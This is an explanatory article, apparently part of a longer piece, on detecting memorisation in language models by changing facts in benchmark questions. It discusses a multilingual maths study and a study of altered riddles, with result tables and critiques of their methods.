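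A question with a missing fact has no right answer for a model to move to. If researchers change the fact instead, they can check whether the answer changes correctly. Suppose Maya buys 5 pencils instead of 4. The possible answers are now:

- 5 dollars, which is correct and shows that the model took account of the change
- 8 dollars, the old answer, which suggests that the model recalled the original or overlooked the change
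- any other amount, which points to a different mistake

If the number is deleted, a model that used it properly and a model that is merely confused by the gap may both stop answering 8. Changing the number helps tell them apart, because only the first model is likely to answer 5. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises and Gu and colleagues' swapped medical images worked in the same way.

### Changed numbers in eleven languages

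Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used changed facts to investigate how three R1-Distill-Qwen models could solve some of the school mathematics problems in MGSM without writing out any reasoning. The models might have worked out the answers internally or memorised them.

The researchers altered the problems that each model had solved in this way at least once in ten attempts. In one version, they changed a single number so that the old answer would be wrong. In another, they reworded and reordered the problem but kept its meaning. The table gives results for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, in five of the eleven languages. A problem counts if any of ten attempts gave the answer in question.

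| Language | Changed number: old answer, no written reasoning | Changed number: old answer, with reasoning | Reworded: correct, no written reasoning | Reworded: correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Chinese | 28% | 19% | 91% | 96% |
| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |
| Telugu | 33% | 18% | 76% | 78% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly calculated afresh. The figures for old answers probably overstate memorisation. In about 10% of the edited problems the answer had not changed, so even a perfect solver would have given the "old" answer. Allowing ten attempts per problem also gave the models more chances to produce the old answer. If each attempt had a 3.5% chance of producing it, about 30% of problems would show at least one match.

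However, a low rate of old answers doesn't show that the models recalculated correctly, because Liu and colleagues scored the changed problems by matches with the old answer, not by accuracy on the new one. A model that replied with random numbers would almost never match the old answer, so it would seem to have recalculated nearly every time. Reporting the share of correct new answers would fix this.

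The reworded problems also provide only limited evidence against memorisation. Rewording prevents a model from relying on memorising the exact text, but the numbers stay the same, and a model might identify a memorised problem from them. Lan and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when they changed the numbers as well as the wording.

The fall from 100% to 81% in English may not come from the new wording either. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has only a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Some of the selected problems would therefore have gone unsolved in a second round even if nothing had changed. Liu and colleagues could have measured this by running the original problems again.

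### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles so that the obvious answer became correct. In one original riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

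Nine models answered each riddle ten times, with a one-sentence explanation and without extended reasoning. They averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. One hundred people, who answered six riddles each, averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

To measure recall, the researchers used the prefix test from mathematics. They gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model reproduced almost word for word.

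| Model | Originals reproduced | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
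| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Fascendini and colleagues then compared recall with accuracy riddle by riddle, allowing for general differences between models and between riddles. They reported odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high (95% interval 1.10 to 1.84), but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high (0.64 to 0.90).

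These opposite effects are much better evidence of memorisation than the overall drop in accuracy. Remembering the original answer should raise accuracy on the original riddle and lower it on the changed version, where that answer is no longer right. A harder riddle or a weaker model should lower accuracy on both versions.

The odds ratios also give a rough idea of how much recall matters. Applied to the average scores, they would give about 89% on an original question and 44% on its altered version when recall is one standard deviation above the mean, and about 80% and 57% when it is one standard deviation below. The gap therefore grows from about 22 points to 45 as recall improves, but it is considerable even when recall is fairly poor.

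A general habit of looking for tricks in anything that resembles a riddle could explain the rest. The researchers found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles involved a trick interpretation, but they recorded the type of interpretation, not whether the model gave the original riddle's answer. Counting how often models gave the original answer would help distinguish memory of a particular riddle from the general habit.

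A model that remembers a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many of the original riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it scored 86.0% on the altered versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6%. The other models might also do better with extended reasoning, which would give them more chance to detect the changed words.

### The difficulty of the changed question

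An edited question can be harder than the original, so accuracy can fall even without memorisation. If the pencils cost 3.35 dollars instead of 3, the method is the same but the arithmetic is harder. Edits can also make a question harder to interpret. When Holzer and colleagues retold one of their attribution problems as a story, accuracy fell from 7 out of 8 to 3 out of 8. The story hid that some outputs were identical by giving them different names.

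The human results partly answer this objection for the riddles, because people found the altered versions easier. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had clearly seen many of them. Someone who has long known the egg riddle might also miss that only five people took an egg. Testing people who knew the originals would show whether this kind of mistake is specific to language models.

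A few of the altered riddles also have debatable answers. One asks when Christmas ends, and the only accepted answer is 25 December, although someone who counts the twelve days of Christmas would say early January.

Counting old answers separately from other errors also helps, since harder arithmetic should produce more wrong answers of every kind, not just more 8s. But a model can also give the old answer by chance or through a natural mistake. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by editing post-cutoff control questions in the same way. If the model gives old answers much more often on edited benchmark questions than on edited controls of similar difficulty, memorisation is the likely reason.
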